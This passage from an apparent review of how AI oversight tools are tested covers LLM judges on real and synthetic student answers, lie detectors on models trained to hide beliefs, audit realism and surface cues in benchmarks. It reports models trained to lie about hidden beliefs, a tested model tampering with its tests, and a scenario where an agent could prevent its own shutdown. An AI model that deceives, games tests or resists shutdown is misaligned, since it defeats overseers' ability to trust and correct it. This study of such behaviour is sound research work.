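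This fault made a judge look worse than it was, so instructed failures do not always overstate a judge's reliability. It also made the judges' other tendencies hard to measure. When DeepSeek judged Turkish answers, it chose an answer with a bullet point over the same answer without one 43% of the time if the answers were one or two words long, and 81% of the time if they had at least sixteen words.

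Ballı argues that rule-made cases are safer in this respect, because a program can reapply the rule to the correct answer and check that the result matches the test case. Ballı tested this with a rule that changed the first number in each of 50 sentences, but was made to silently skip 20 of them. Comparing each sentence with its original found all 20. This test slightly overstates the advantage of rules, because the same comparison would have caught the 12.2% of DeepSeek's answers that were copies. A word count would have caught most of DeepSeek's other answers, which averaged about two words, compared with 47 for Gemini's. Rules have a clearer advantage for subtle faults, because no simple program will detect when a model told to write a false answer writes a fluent one that happens to be true.

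Ballı's advice is to read 15 to 20 items from each generation condition before calculating anything. If a share p of the items are faulty, the number n that someone must read to have a probability C of meeting at least one is

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For a 99% chance of finding at least one faulty item, this gives 13 items when 30% are faulty and 44 when 10% are. The reader would need 382 to find one of the 1.2% that were still invalid after the repair. Reading 20 items will therefore expose a broken program but will probably miss a small share of wrong labels, which can matter, as it did in Mahmud's initial set of designs.

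### Real students and simulated students

In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared real failures with simulated ones. They collected 224 handwritten answers by high school students to 14 exam problems on topics such as trigonometry, sequences and derivatives, with 16 answers per problem. For each student answer, they had a language model write an answer to the same problem. They used several models of varying ability, most of them small, and told each one that it was a high school student. Experts marked both sets by the same procedure. The marks were spread similarly, with 26% of the student answers and 30% of the synthetic ones in the lowest band.

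Four language models then judged the answers. For each answer, a model received the problem, a reference solution with a marking scheme, and the answer itself. Mao and colleagues counted a difference of two or more points from the expert's mark as severe. Full marks were 14 points in their published examples.

| Judge | Severely misgraded, students | Severely misgraded, synthetic | Exact agreement, students | Exact agreement, synthetic |
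|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.7% | 12.8% | 37.7% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.1% | 26.9% | 33.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 26.3% | 17.4% | 37.9% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.7% | 43.4% | 25.9% | 37.4% |

All four judges did worse on the real students' answers than on the synthetic ones. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of severe misgrading more than doubled, while DeepSeek-V3.2's rose by only 5.3 points. With about 220 answers in each set, a 5.3-point rise is roughly one standard error and could be due to chance. DeepSeek's exact agreement fell by a more convincing 11.5 points. DeepSeek was also the worst judge on both sets, so a small gap between synthetic and real scores can mean that a grader is bad at both.

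Ambiguous marking schemes do not explain the judges' poor results on student answers. A second person marked 50 of these answers and gave the same mark as the first expert on 82% of them, and their marks never differed by two points or more. The check did not include synthetic answers, so it cannot show whether people also find those easier to mark.

Mao and colleagues examined 64 student answers that Gemini had severely misgraded. The disagreement was over how heavily to penalise a mistake in 26 cases, gaps in the logic in 20, and skipped steps or unusual presentation in 18. One student made an algebra mistake early in a trigonometry problem, and the expert gave the answer 2 points out of 14. Gemini identified the mistake but still awarded 11, giving credit for later work on the wrong function.

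The judges' instructions to focus on "mathematical understanding rather than formatting" may have encouraged this leniency. The experts took off marks for missing steps, and students under exam conditions probably skip more steps than models prompted to give clear reasoning and all necessary calculations. Part of the gap may therefore come from a difference in marking policy rather than from the judges' ability to find errors.

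Changes to the prompt did not fix the problem. When Mao and colleagues told Gemini to verify each step before scoring, the rate of severe misgrading on student answers rose from 28.7% to 34.8%. When they instead showed it two marked student answers to the same problem, the rate fell slightly from 28.7% to 26.0%, but the rate on synthetic answers rose to 17.9%. This halved the gap between the two rates, mostly because Gemini got worse at grading the synthetic answers.

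Mao and colleagues looked for an explanation in the errors. They took the passages where answers lost marks, 278 from students and 328 from models, and used an embedding model to turn each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. The models' errors were more tightly bunched, with an average distance to the nearest neighbours of 0.114, compared with 0.176 for students. Some bunching was to be expected, because the student answers came from 16 different people, while the synthetic answers came from a small group of models, most of which answered each problem more than once. Much of the bunching came from one family of models, since leaving out the Qwen models raised the ratio of the two distances from 0.65 to 0.85, where 1 would mean no difference.

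They also measured how well a language model could predict each step of a faulty passage from the steps before it. Their score is the highest next-token probability that the model gives to any token in the actual next step. It averaged 0.110 for passages by students and 0.327 for passages by models. Two other predicting models gave similar results, as did perplexity, a standard measure of how surprising a text is. Student errors are clearly less familiar to language models, but it is uncertain whether this is why judges misgrade them. A more direct test would check whether the judges did worst on the least predictable answers to each problem.

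The last experiment tested whether untidy writing caused the misgrading. Mao and colleagues took 72 student answers that the judge had severely misgraded and had a model rewrite them in textbook style without changing the mathematics. The judge still severely misgraded 88.9% of them. This is only limited evidence against style as the cause, for two reasons. The sample contained only answers that the judge had already got wrong, so it could not show how rewriting affects the rest. The rewriting also failed to make the answers resemble model output by the team's own measure, since the average predictability of the steps fell from 0.110 to 0.060. The experiment shows that tidying up does not help much, but it leaves open what would happen if student answers read like a model's.

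RealMath-Eval matters most for graders that will mark human work, such as those in tutoring software. It is less relevant to graders that mark only model output, because its prompt told the models to solve the problems as students without telling them to make mistakes, so their errors were natural for models of their size. The narrower lesson for test designers is that a role in a prompt changes how a model presents its answer, but not the kinds of mistakes it makes.

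### Lies and beliefs

Lie detectors are the hardest oversight models to test with instructed failures. A lie is commonly defined as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false, so researchers need evidence about what a model believes to label its statement a lie. There are few natural examples, and nearly every test set relies on models that researchers have told or trained to lie.

Smith and colleagues describe several ways the labels can be wrong. The behaviour may be a reflex. If researchers train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, it is probably not trying to make Alice believe anything. A model told to deceive someone in a fictional scene may just be playing a part. A prompt can also change what the model believes, making its false statement honest. They also consider workarounds, such as fine-tuning models to deceive and taking labels from a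 model's written reasoning. They find these useful but expect most to have similar problems.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested whether detectors that work on instructed lies also work on lies instilled by training. For the instructed lies, they wrote 64 prompts that push a model to lie about trivia and 64 that encourage honesty, and used only questions the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. This gave about 5,000 cases, on which they tested detectors with 31 models.

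For the trained lies, they first looked at seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something. They found little evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about, so they trained 13 of their own from two Qwen models. The team kept only answers in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief, and also checked whether the belief affected other tasks. One model, for example, treats the user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When a user asked it to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it chose the feminine form of the verb. On tasks of this kind, the gender models acted on their supposed belief 60% of the time in the Qwen 3.5 versions and 78% in the Qwen 3.6 versions.

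Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors. The Apollo probe uses a model's activations while the model answers. The Did-You-Lie probe uses its activations while it answers a question about whether it has just lied. The third detector uses the probabilities the model assigns to each reply when given fifty unrelated yes-or-no questions. The fourth is a language model judge that reads the model's reasoning as well as its answer. The table gives median results for the first three. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements accepted, so guessing scores 0.5.

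| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Area under the curve, instructed lies | Area under the curve, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The accuracies fell further than the areas under the curve. The Apollo probe still ranked lies above honest statements fairly often, but at its threshold it did little better than guessing. The team had set each threshold so that 1% of ordinary chat answers would trigger an alarm, and those thresholds evidently did not suit the new cases. Part of the lost accuracy is therefore a calibration failure, which might be fixed by resetting the thresholds with some labelled examples of the new kind.

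The two sets differ in content as well as training, since one contains lies about trivia and the other contains denials of a hidden behaviour. To separate these effects, the team gave untrained models the original instructions to keep the gender secret. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions scored near chance even then, so their high scores on instructed lies about trivia did not extend to a different sort of instructed lie. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on these instructed secrets, so training probably caused its lower score on the trained models.

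The judge that read the models' reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues point out that this figure overstates the judge's performance, because they excluded every lie that did not show in the reasoning. The problem is hard to avoid, since proving that a model believes something is already a form of lie detection. The trained models had also learned from transcripts that instructed models produced, so even their lies originated in prompts. Lies that arise in some other way could be easier or harder to detect.

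Earlier results are similar. Cooney and colleagues report that detectors of the Apollo and unrelated-question types scored near chance in many settings of Liars' Bench, a 2025 dataset from Kretschmar and colleagues that contains instructed and trained lies. The Apollo probe was originally reported to catch at least 96% of deceptive answers with a false alarm rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues corrected an apparent mistake in how the code set the threshold, the share fell to 73.2%.

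*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports much better scores. Jev is a commercial model that answers questions about a text with probabilities instead of prose. With one generic question per benchmark, its median area under the curve was 0.886 across 31 benchmarks. These cover many kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, privacy violations and prompt injection, so 0.886 does not measure how well Jev detects lies specifically.

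The deception data in that study were 540 cases with answers from Gemma-2-2B, a very small model, on DeceptionBench and three sets from the MASK benchmark. Language model judges labeled the cases, and Guo and colleagues did not check the labels against human ones. This may matter because, across all failure types, Jev's median was 0.949 on benchmarks with unchecked labels and 0.872 on those with checked labels, perhaps partly because Jev shares some of the judges' tendencies.

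Lies in the MASK cases are also easier to detect than the secrets of the trained Qwen models. According to Guo and colleagues, the text that Jev reads in the MASK cases includes the belief that the answer contradicts, so a detector can find the lie by comparing two passages. The Qwen models' visible answers contain no such clue. Smith and colleagues use a MASK case to illustrate how hard it is to tell deception from role-play. Jev's results suggest that a cheap detector can usefully spot contradictions and many other visible failures, but they do not conflict with the poor results on hidden beliefs.

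### Telling synthetic transcripts from real ones

For longer cases, such as a coding agent's whole session, a researcher can measure how artificial the material looks. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) did this in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* for Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model, the auditor, plays the user and simulates the computer system for the model under test. They were concerned that a model might behave better than usual if it recognised a test. But the same transcripts could serve as test cases for a monitor, which would also be exposed to whatever makes them look artificial.

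They showed a language model judge one Petri transcript and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic:

realism win rate = pairs in which the judge prefers the synthetic transcript / all pairs

A rate of 50% would mean that the judge could not tell synthetic transcripts from real ones. In 50 audits designed to get a coding agent to tamper with its tests, the average was 4.6%. After the team gave the auditor real system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model), real tool definitions and real code, the average rose to 32.8%. In explaining how it had spotted the synthetic transcripts, the judge now cited excessive cleanness much less often. It cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often, presumably because the more complicated environment was harder for the auditor to keep track of.

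Real materials helped less when the situation was implausible. In a scenario where the agent could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero even with the added resources. A more detailed scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding resources to that scenario raised it to 19.3%. Examples of real user messages did little to improve tests of ordinary chat. Judges can also mistake real transcripts for tests. When Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with each other, the judge tended to pick conversations with harmful requests as less realistic. Most serious failures are unusual, so a low win rate may mean only that the test shows an unusual failure.

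The tested model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tampered with its tests at about the same rate when the audits were more realistic. For a monitor, a low win rate does the most harm when the bad transcripts are synthetic and the good ones are real, because the monitor can then score well by detecting artificiality. If the auditor writes both, artificiality is a much weaker clue to which transcripts are bad.

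The measure is flawed because it depends on the order in which judges see the transcripts. In experiments from March and April 2026, Menon showed judges the same pairs in both orders, using ten Petri transcripts and ten real ones. The judges found a synthetic transcript more realistic when it came second. The win rate differed between the two positions by 30 to 43 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the judge used for Kissane and colleagues' main results, and by 7 to 9 points for Claude Opus 4.5. The bias also appeared when Menon gave the auditor real deployment resources and used Sonnet as the judge.

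Showing each pair in both orders removes the advantage of coming second, but position bias still pulls the win rate towards 50%, which makes poor imitations look better than they are. Suppose a judge picks the second transcript in 40% of pairs regardless of content and correctly spots the synthetic one in all the others. With balanced orders, the synthetic transcripts would still win 20% of the time, although the judge could identify every one of them when it went by content.

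The comparisons had a problem besides position. Menon also had the judges rate each transcript on its own from 0 to 10, and no synthetic transcript had a higher average score than any real one, which implies a win rate of 0%. With balanced orders, Menon observed win rates of 28% to 45% for Sonnet and 4.4% to 7% for Opus. The rise from 4.6% to 32.8% is still good evidence that real materials help, since Kissane and colleagues also found an improvement with separate realism ratings, but it is much weaker evidence that a third of the improved transcripts could pass for real.

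## Surface cues that reveal the right answer

When only the bad transcripts in a test are synthetic, their artificial look is an artifact, a property of the test data that correlates with the right label but has nothing to do with the task. A decision rule that relies on an artifact is a shortcut. Most artifacts are much harder to notice than a clumsily simulated coding session, and they can be as small as the shape of a quotation mark.

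### How a cue gets into a test

Artifacts arise when good and bad cases come from different processes. Each process leaves traces in the text, such as a typical length, a layout, or the writer's favourite words. Any trace that is more common in one class than the other helps predict the label.

Take the arithmetic grader from the first section. Suppose that the correct solutions come from a textbook whose authors like tidy numbers, so 60% of the final answers end in 0 or 5. A program makes the wrong solutions by replacing the final answer with a random number, and only 20% of those end in 0 or 5. A grader could then accept every answer that ends in 0 or 5 and reject the rest. It would be right about 60% of the correct solutions and 80% of the wrong ones, or 70% overall, without doing any arithmetic. In general, if a trace appears in a share a of the good cases and a smaller share b of the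 bad ones, and the classes are equally large, then

accuracy from the cue alone = (a + 1 − b) / 2

A real grader would also be able to solve some of the problems. Suppose it solves 60% of them and guesses on the rest. Without the cue, it would score 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%. With the cue, it scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88%. The extra 8 points belong to the difficulty term. If wrong answers in use end in 0 or 5 as often as right ones do, the grader's accuracy is 80%. If models tend to pick round numbers when they can't solve a problem, so that 80% of their wrong answers end in 0 or 5, the cue is misleading and accuracy drops to 76%.

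A grader can come to rely on the last digit in two ways. It may have trained on cases from the same program, so that training rewarded it for using the cue. If the cue had predicted the label perfectly, training would have given it no incentive to learn arithmetic. Alternatively, the grader may be a general-purpose language model that has never seen the program's output but already rates tidy answers as more plausible, a bias that happens to agree with the answer key. This bias may arise because most exercises in its training text have tidy answers.

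Both graders score too high, but they need different remedies. The developer of the trained grader has to remove the cue from the training data and retrain, since cleaning only the test would make the score accurate but leave the grader faulty. The untrained judge has no grading data to fix, so its developer can clean the test to get an accurate score, measure the bias separately, and then decide whether to change the prompt, change the judge or accept the bias. To find out which problem a trained grader has, a developer can take the model as it was before grading training and test it on pairs of answers that differ only in the cue. If that model already shows a preference, the preference did not come from the grading data.

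### Early evidence from sentence pairs

Researchers first studied such cues closely in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies, contradicts or leaves open another (the hypothesis). To build the large datasets, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. Workers took shortcuts, such as adding "not" or "never" to produce a contradiction.

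Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier that saw only the hypothesis. The task should be impossible without the premise, yet the classifier was right on about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MultiNLI, two standard datasets where guessing is right about a third of the time. Poliak and colleagues tested hypothesis-only models on ten datasets the same year. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), these models did better on six of them than always guessing the most common label.

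In 2019, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published HANS, which tests for a different shortcut. A model using this shortcut assumes that a premise implies any hypothesis made from its own words. "The lawyer near the judge laughed" does not imply "The judge laughed", but models trained on MultiNLI usually treated such pairs as implications and scored far below chance on them. A hypothesis-only classifier could not detect this shortcut, because the shortcut depends on comparing the two sentences.

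In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues grouped similar failures from several fields under the name "shortcut learning". They defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real-world use. One of their examples was an image classifier that recognises cows on grass but misses them on a beach.

### RewardBench's mathematics pairs

The same problem appeared in RewardBench, an early and widely used benchmark for reward models. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) criticises its mathematics subset because the right and wrong answers looked different. People had written the right answers and a model had written the wrong ones, and people often skip steps, according to the project's web page. A reward model could therefore pick the right answer by recognising whether a person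 or a model had written it.

The criticism is correct about how the data was made. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) itself describes the 447 pairs as "Human vs. buggy LLM answers". A follow-up paper, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025), found that the human solutions averaged 218.9 tokens and the machine-generated ones 407.1. One problem asks for the smallest positive k that makes 240k a perfect cube. The human solution reaches the correct answer, 900, in two terse steps, while an early version of GPT-4 takes eight chatty steps to reach 225, which is wrong. The two solutions can be told apart by length and style, without factorising 240.

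Formatting was an even plainer cue. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) report in *reWordBench* that every right answer put its final result in a LaTeX box, while every wrong answer put it under the heading "Answer". When they swapped the two formats, a reward model's accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%.

The 73% probably underestimates the reward model's real ability, because swapping makes the cue favor the wrong answer. Let m be the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's when both have the same format, and b the amount a box adds to an answer's score. The score difference is m + b in the original pairs and m − b in the swapped ones. If b is positive and about the same in every pair, accuracy with identical formats must lie between 73% and 95%.

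Reference solutions in the MATH dataset box their final answers, so a reward model trained on comparisons involving them could have learned to favor boxed answers. It is uncertain whether the reward models learned this bias from comparisons or already had it.

Kim and colleagues' follow-up also tested the effect of authorship. They had GPT-4o rewrite the human solutions in its own step-by-step style and compared these with the same wrong answers. They then replaced the wrong answers with ones drawn at random from various models, which made right and wrong answers similar in length. The table shows pairwise accuracy for six of their 14 reward models.

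| Reward model | Original pairs | Right answers rewritten | Right answers rewritten, wrong answers from various models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant 1.4B | 95.1 | 20.2 | 50.6 |
| InternLM2 7B | 94.9 | 79.3 | 75.1 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 98.7 | 87.8 | 67.5 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 97.8 | 98.1 | 68.9 |
| GRM Gemma 2B | 66.9 | 98.4 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM 7B | 66.4 | 65.2 | 88.9 |

The OpenAssistant model fell from near the top to far below chance when only the wording of the right answers changed. Kim and colleagues suspect a length bias. Whatever the cause, the model was very unlikely to be checking the mathematics, since it scored about 50% when the answers were similar in length.

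Rewriting did not remove the cues for every reward model. Accuracy fell for eight of the 14 and rose for six, and GRM Gemma 2B reached 98.4% although it scored below 50% in the last column. It presumably scored GPT-4o's style higher, in which case the rewriting replaced one cue with another. A developer who tries to clean a test by passing only one class through a language model runs the same risk.

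Between the first column and the last, accuracy fell for all nine ordinary reward models but rose for four of the five process reward models, including Qwen's. Process reward models score each step, so they may penalize terse human solutions for skipping some. The last column also uses different wrong answers, which may be easier or harder to detect, so these changes don't measure the artifact's effect alone. Even so, the criticism holds up well for ordinary reward models, whereas the artifact mostly lowered process reward models' scores on the original pairs.

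Kim and colleagues' replacement benchmark, RewardMATH, compares one rewritten right answer with nine wrong ones. *AceMath* (2024) contrasts accuracies above 95% on RewardBench with scores of around 30% or lower for most reward models on RewardMATH. Much of that drop occurs because beating nine answers is harder than beating one, not because of artifacts. InternLM2 7B fell from 94.9% on the original pairs to 75.1% on the pairs in the last column, and then to 37.3% when it had to rank the right answer above nine wrong ones. About 20 points of the fall came from changing the answers and 38 from adding more wrong ones.

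Labels can also carry cues. Wang's *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025* (2025) gives the example of RewardBench's hard chat questions. GPT-4 chose the preferred answer in many subsets, and people chose it in others. Reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences performed unevenly across the two kinds of subset. They had apparently learned GPT-4's stylistic preferences, which the benchmark counts as skill in the subsets where GPT-4 chose the preferred answers.

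### Length and human preference

Natural data can contain shortcuts too. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations, which uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two chatbots. The prompts and replies are real, with no inserted errors. On the hard prompts, a rule that prefers the longer reply agreed with the voters 59.8% of the time, compared with 59.3% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a reward model with 340 billion parameters.

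A gap of half a point on 5,195 hard prompts is well within chance, so Nemotron and the length rule are best treated as tied. The tie does not mean that Nemotron was measuring length, because the two graders got different pairs right. When LMArena used each grader's choices to rank 20 chatbots, Nemotron's ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with the voters' ranking, compared with 0.34 for the length rule's.

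The length rule also failed on a second part of the benchmark, where the better answer is the one that is verifiably correct. There it averaged 46% across five subjects, below the 50% expected from guessing, while Nemotron averaged 61%. On programming problems, the longer program was the correct one only 31% of the time. If a grader favored longer answers, testing it on the votes alone would not have revealed this problem.

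Whether length is an artifact in the votes depends on what the test is for. If people prefer longer replies because they contain more useful information, length is a legitimate but crude clue to what people want. It becomes an artifact when the developer uses votes as a substitute for measuring correctness or helpfulness. Some later benchmarks therefore control for style.

### Finding the cues

Researchers have several ways to check a test for artifacts, but all of them look for cues that give away the answer. A test can pass every check and still be too easy, as the closely matched multiplication errors of Wu, Kapur and colleagues were.

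A partial-input baseline generalises the hypothesis-only classifier. The researcher hides a part of each case that the task requires, trains a simple classifier on the rest, and tests it on unseen cases. For the arithmetic grader, this could mean showing only the final number. If the classifier scores well above chance, the visible part contains a surface cue. Hiding only the question would not establish this, because a solution that says 4 × 6 = 27 is wrong whatever the question was, and a classifier could score above chance by detecting such errors.

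Such a baseline shows that a cue exists, but a particular grader may not use it. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) took models that did the full task and removed the premises at test time. On MultiNLI, three transformer models, including BERT, scored between 35.2% and 35.5%, while always guessing the most common label scored 35.4%. An older type of network scored 45.2%. The transformers apparently did not use the hypothesis cues, but they could behave differently with a premise present, because a missing one is such an odd input. BERT also did badly on HANS, so passing this check did not mean it was free of shortcuts.

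Top-feature inspection can identify a cue. The researcher trains a simple model on words or short strings of characters, then reads through the ones that most strongly predict each label. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, used this on posts that Reddit moderators had removed or kept. The top features included names from the news, which can indicate when a post was written. The removed posts covered eleven months, but the kept posts for most of the forums covered between one and six days, so a model could use a post's date to guess whether moderators had removed it. After the team collected kept posts from the whole period, the simple model's area under the curve fell from 0.806 to 0.760 on the humour forums.

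The method finds only features that the simple model can represent, and only if someone looks. Spangher and colleagues balanced the lengths and removed duplicates in another of their datasets, but overlooked a standard message from a moderation bot. They say a list of telltale three-word phrases would have exposed it immediately.

They also tested their wider screening procedure by planting cues, including a footnote mark added to 55% of the well-liked jokes and 15% of the others. Guessing from that mark alone would give 70% accuracy by the formula above. The procedure found every planted cue, which is reassuring, but planted cues are a kind of injected error, and accidental cues may be harder to find.

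Minimal pairs test the grader instead of the data. The researcher takes a case, changes one thing that should not matter, and checks whether the verdict changes. Ballı did this by comparing the same answer with and without a bullet point. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues applied 28 changes to RewardBench cases, such as paraphrasing the text, adding typos, or putting the comment "bad" after every line of both programs in a pair. A reward model they trained in the standard way lost 20.7 points of accuracy on the reasoning questions.

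They then trained another version to give similar scores to a text and its paraphrase. This version lost 15.8 points, and the improvement extended to changes that were not in its training. Its accuracy on the unaltered reasoning questions was 84.9%, compared with 86.6% for the standard version, which may have gained some of those extra 1.7 points from cues. Minimal pairs give unusually direct evidence that a grader has a bias, but passing them rules out only the biases that someone thought to test.

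### Giving both classes the same treatment

The most thorough remedy is to process the good and bad cases identically, so that processing leaves no differences between them. Spangher and colleagues show how hard this can be. In their example, the task was to tell the editors' finalists from other entries in the *New Yorker* cartoon caption contest. The finalists came from the magazine's system, which uses curly quotation marks, while the other entries came from a research website and had straight quotation marks or none.

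A simple classifier that used embeddings of the captions had an area under the curve of 0.996, even though the split kept all the captions from any one contest together. That is implausibly high for predicting an editor's sense of humour. After the team standardised quotation marks, dashes and special characters, and removed quotation marks around whole captions, the area fell to 0.730.

Surface cues still remained. The team compared a model that used whole words with one that used strings of three to five characters, which can pick up punctuation. The word model scored about 0.565 and the character model up to 0.667, so punctuation still helped distinguish finalists from other entries. Twenty-four kinds of symbol, including line breaks and emoji, appeared only in entries that had not become finalists. Editors had also tidied the endings, so 85% of the finalists' captions ended with a full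 stop, compared with 69% of the others, and 1.6% ended with an exclamation mark, compared with 12%.

The team therefore converted everything to lower case, deleted all but a few punctuation marks, and stripped the punctuation at the end of each caption. The two models then scored 0.562 and 0.573 on the full set. These models are simpler than the original classifier, so their scores cannot be compared directly with 0.730. But after the first cleaning, surface cues still revealed the right answer, even though the score looked believable.

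Cleaning the text cannot remove some cues, because they come from how researchers collected it. For a set of very short stories, Spangher and colleagues first took most of the prize-winning stories from live websites and the others from an internet archive. The source alone predicted the label with an area under the curve of 0.90. When they fetched every story again from the archive, that figure fell to 0.500, the level of guessing, and a word-based model's score fell from 0.799 to 0.541. But they could recover only about 45% of the prize-winning stories this way, down from about 66%.

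For oversight models, the equivalent is to have the same model write both the good and the bad answers under the same instructions, then store and process them in the same way. Heavy text cleaning is often impossible. Deleting most punctuation does little harm to a cartoon caption, but it would ruin a test of code reviewers, because the only error may be a plus sign that should be a minus.

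## Testing on templates, sources and models left out of training

A developer who cannot remove the cues from a dataset can still check whether a grader depends on them by testing it on cases from templates, sources or models left out of training. Many published scores come from an easier test, in which the developer shuffles all the cases, trains the grader on most of them and tests it on the rest.

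### Why a random split leaks

Suppose a program fills in the pattern "[Name] has [a] boxes of [b] eggs and breaks [c]", and makes wrong solutions by changing the result of multiplying a by b. If the problems are shuffled before being split, Maria's four boxes may be in the training data and Tom's five boxes in the test. Tom's numbers are new to the grader, but the wording, the number of steps and the place of the error are not. A grader that learned to check only the multiplication would get a perfect score.

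Researchers call this overlap leakage, and with templates it is almost unavoidable. If a template produces m cases and a fifth of all cases go into the test, the chance that a test case has at least one sibling in the training data is about

1 − 0.2^(m − 1)

This is 80% for a template with two cases and 99.8% for one with five. Most templates produce far more.

*Sanitizing Synthetic Training Data Generation for Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* (2020) describes a dataset with this problem and proposes keeping all questions from the same template on one side of the split. The dataset did not record which template produced each question, so the repair relied on heuristic rules to infer it. Storing a template label with each question would have made those rules unnecessary.

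*Spend Classification Without Leakage* (Gupta, 2026) shows how much leakage can matter in a different field. Gupta tested models that assign product codes to government purchases. Organisations buy the same things repeatedly, so about 60% of the test rows in a random split repeated text from the training data. On California's records, the best simple classifier was right on 56.0% of the repeated descriptions and 31.9% of the new ones. Some of this gap may arise because common items are easier to classify. But in a commercial product that Gupta built, reviewers accepted 32.4% of the suggestions for new descriptions. This is very close to the 31.9% measured in the test, though partly by luck, because the product used different categories.

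Leakage can also change which model looks best. On one of Gupta's datasets, a fine-tuned language model could not be distinguished from a program that looked up the most similar training example under a random split, but the language model led by 2.3 to 3.6 points under three stricter splits. *Refnd* (2026) reports the reverse for biological sequences, where a neural network's large lead over a linear model disappeared under a stricter split.

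### A ladder of stricter splits

A held-out distribution test leaves a whole category of cases out of the training data. The table lists the main options, roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Left out of training | Example for the arithmetic grader | What a lower score can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Slot values | New names and numbers in a familiar pattern | Memorised cases |
| Templates | Problems about trains instead of eggs | Reliance on the wording or layout of a pattern |
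| Error types | Skipped cases, after training on swapped numbers | A check that works for only one kind of mistake |
| Sources | Problems from another team's dataset | Reliance on a dataset's format, topics or labeling habits |
| Generating models | Solutions by a model that wrote none of the training data | Reliance on one model's style or typical mistakes |
| Dates | Solutions from after the training data ends | Changes in users, tasks and models that nobody planned for |

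A random split of templated data tests little more than new slot values. The order of the other rows is only a guide, because a new source usually brings new templates, and an unfamiliar error type can be harder than an unfamiliar source. General-purpose judges have no grading data to split, but the same tests apply to the data the developer used to write the prompt or set the threshold.

Sometimes nobody knows which cases come from the same template or source. For example, criminals build many phishing websites from the same kit, and the kit is usually unknown. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a dataset of phishing websites, therefore excludes from its test set any page that closely resembles a training page.

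These tests can be imprecise even when they include many cases. If 10,000 cases come from twelve templates, a developer who wants to know how well the grader will do on a new template has only twelve observations.

This problem appeared early in detectors of security flaws in program code. In 2020, Chakraborty and colleagues took detectors that had done well on existing datasets, some of them synthetic, and tested them on code from real projects. Performance fell by more than half, partly because of duplicated code and because the detectors had often learned artifacts such as function names. In 2024, Ding and colleagues released PrimeVul, a dataset with fewer duplicates, cleaner labels and test code newer than the training code. A model with 7 billion parameters had an F1 score of 68% on an older dataset and 3% on PrimeVul. The older dataset also came from real projects, so synthetic code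 did not cause that fall. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because they tested models that judged one function at a time. Current language models can explore and run whole programs, and they find many previously unknown flaws in real software.

### Leaving out whole datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tests classifiers of malicious prompts on sources left out of their training. The classifiers are linear probes on the activations of four language models. The workshop paper covers 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, including jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material, such as an email, that a model reads while doing a task. Fomin works at Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents.

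In leave-one-dataset-out testing, a researcher trains a classifier on all the datasets except one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for every dataset:

score on dataset i = metric(classifier trained on all datasets except i, tested on dataset i)

Fomin merged two very similar datasets, which left 17 for this test, and compared it with ordinary cross-validation, which shuffles the prompts into five parts and tests on each after training on the other four.

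| Model supplying the activations | Area under the curve, cross-validation | Area under the curve, datasets left out | Reported gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The two areas in the last row differ by 16.9 points, so one of its three numbers must be slightly off.)

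For Llama, the chance that the probe rates a random harmless prompt as more suspicious than a random malicious one rises from 0.4% to 8.8% when tested on datasets left out of training. The official test sets that came with six of the datasets didn't show this increase. The area under the ROC curve on them was 0.997, because the probe had trained on prompts from the same sources. The effect of leaving a dataset out of training varied widely among those six. When Fomin did this, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another.

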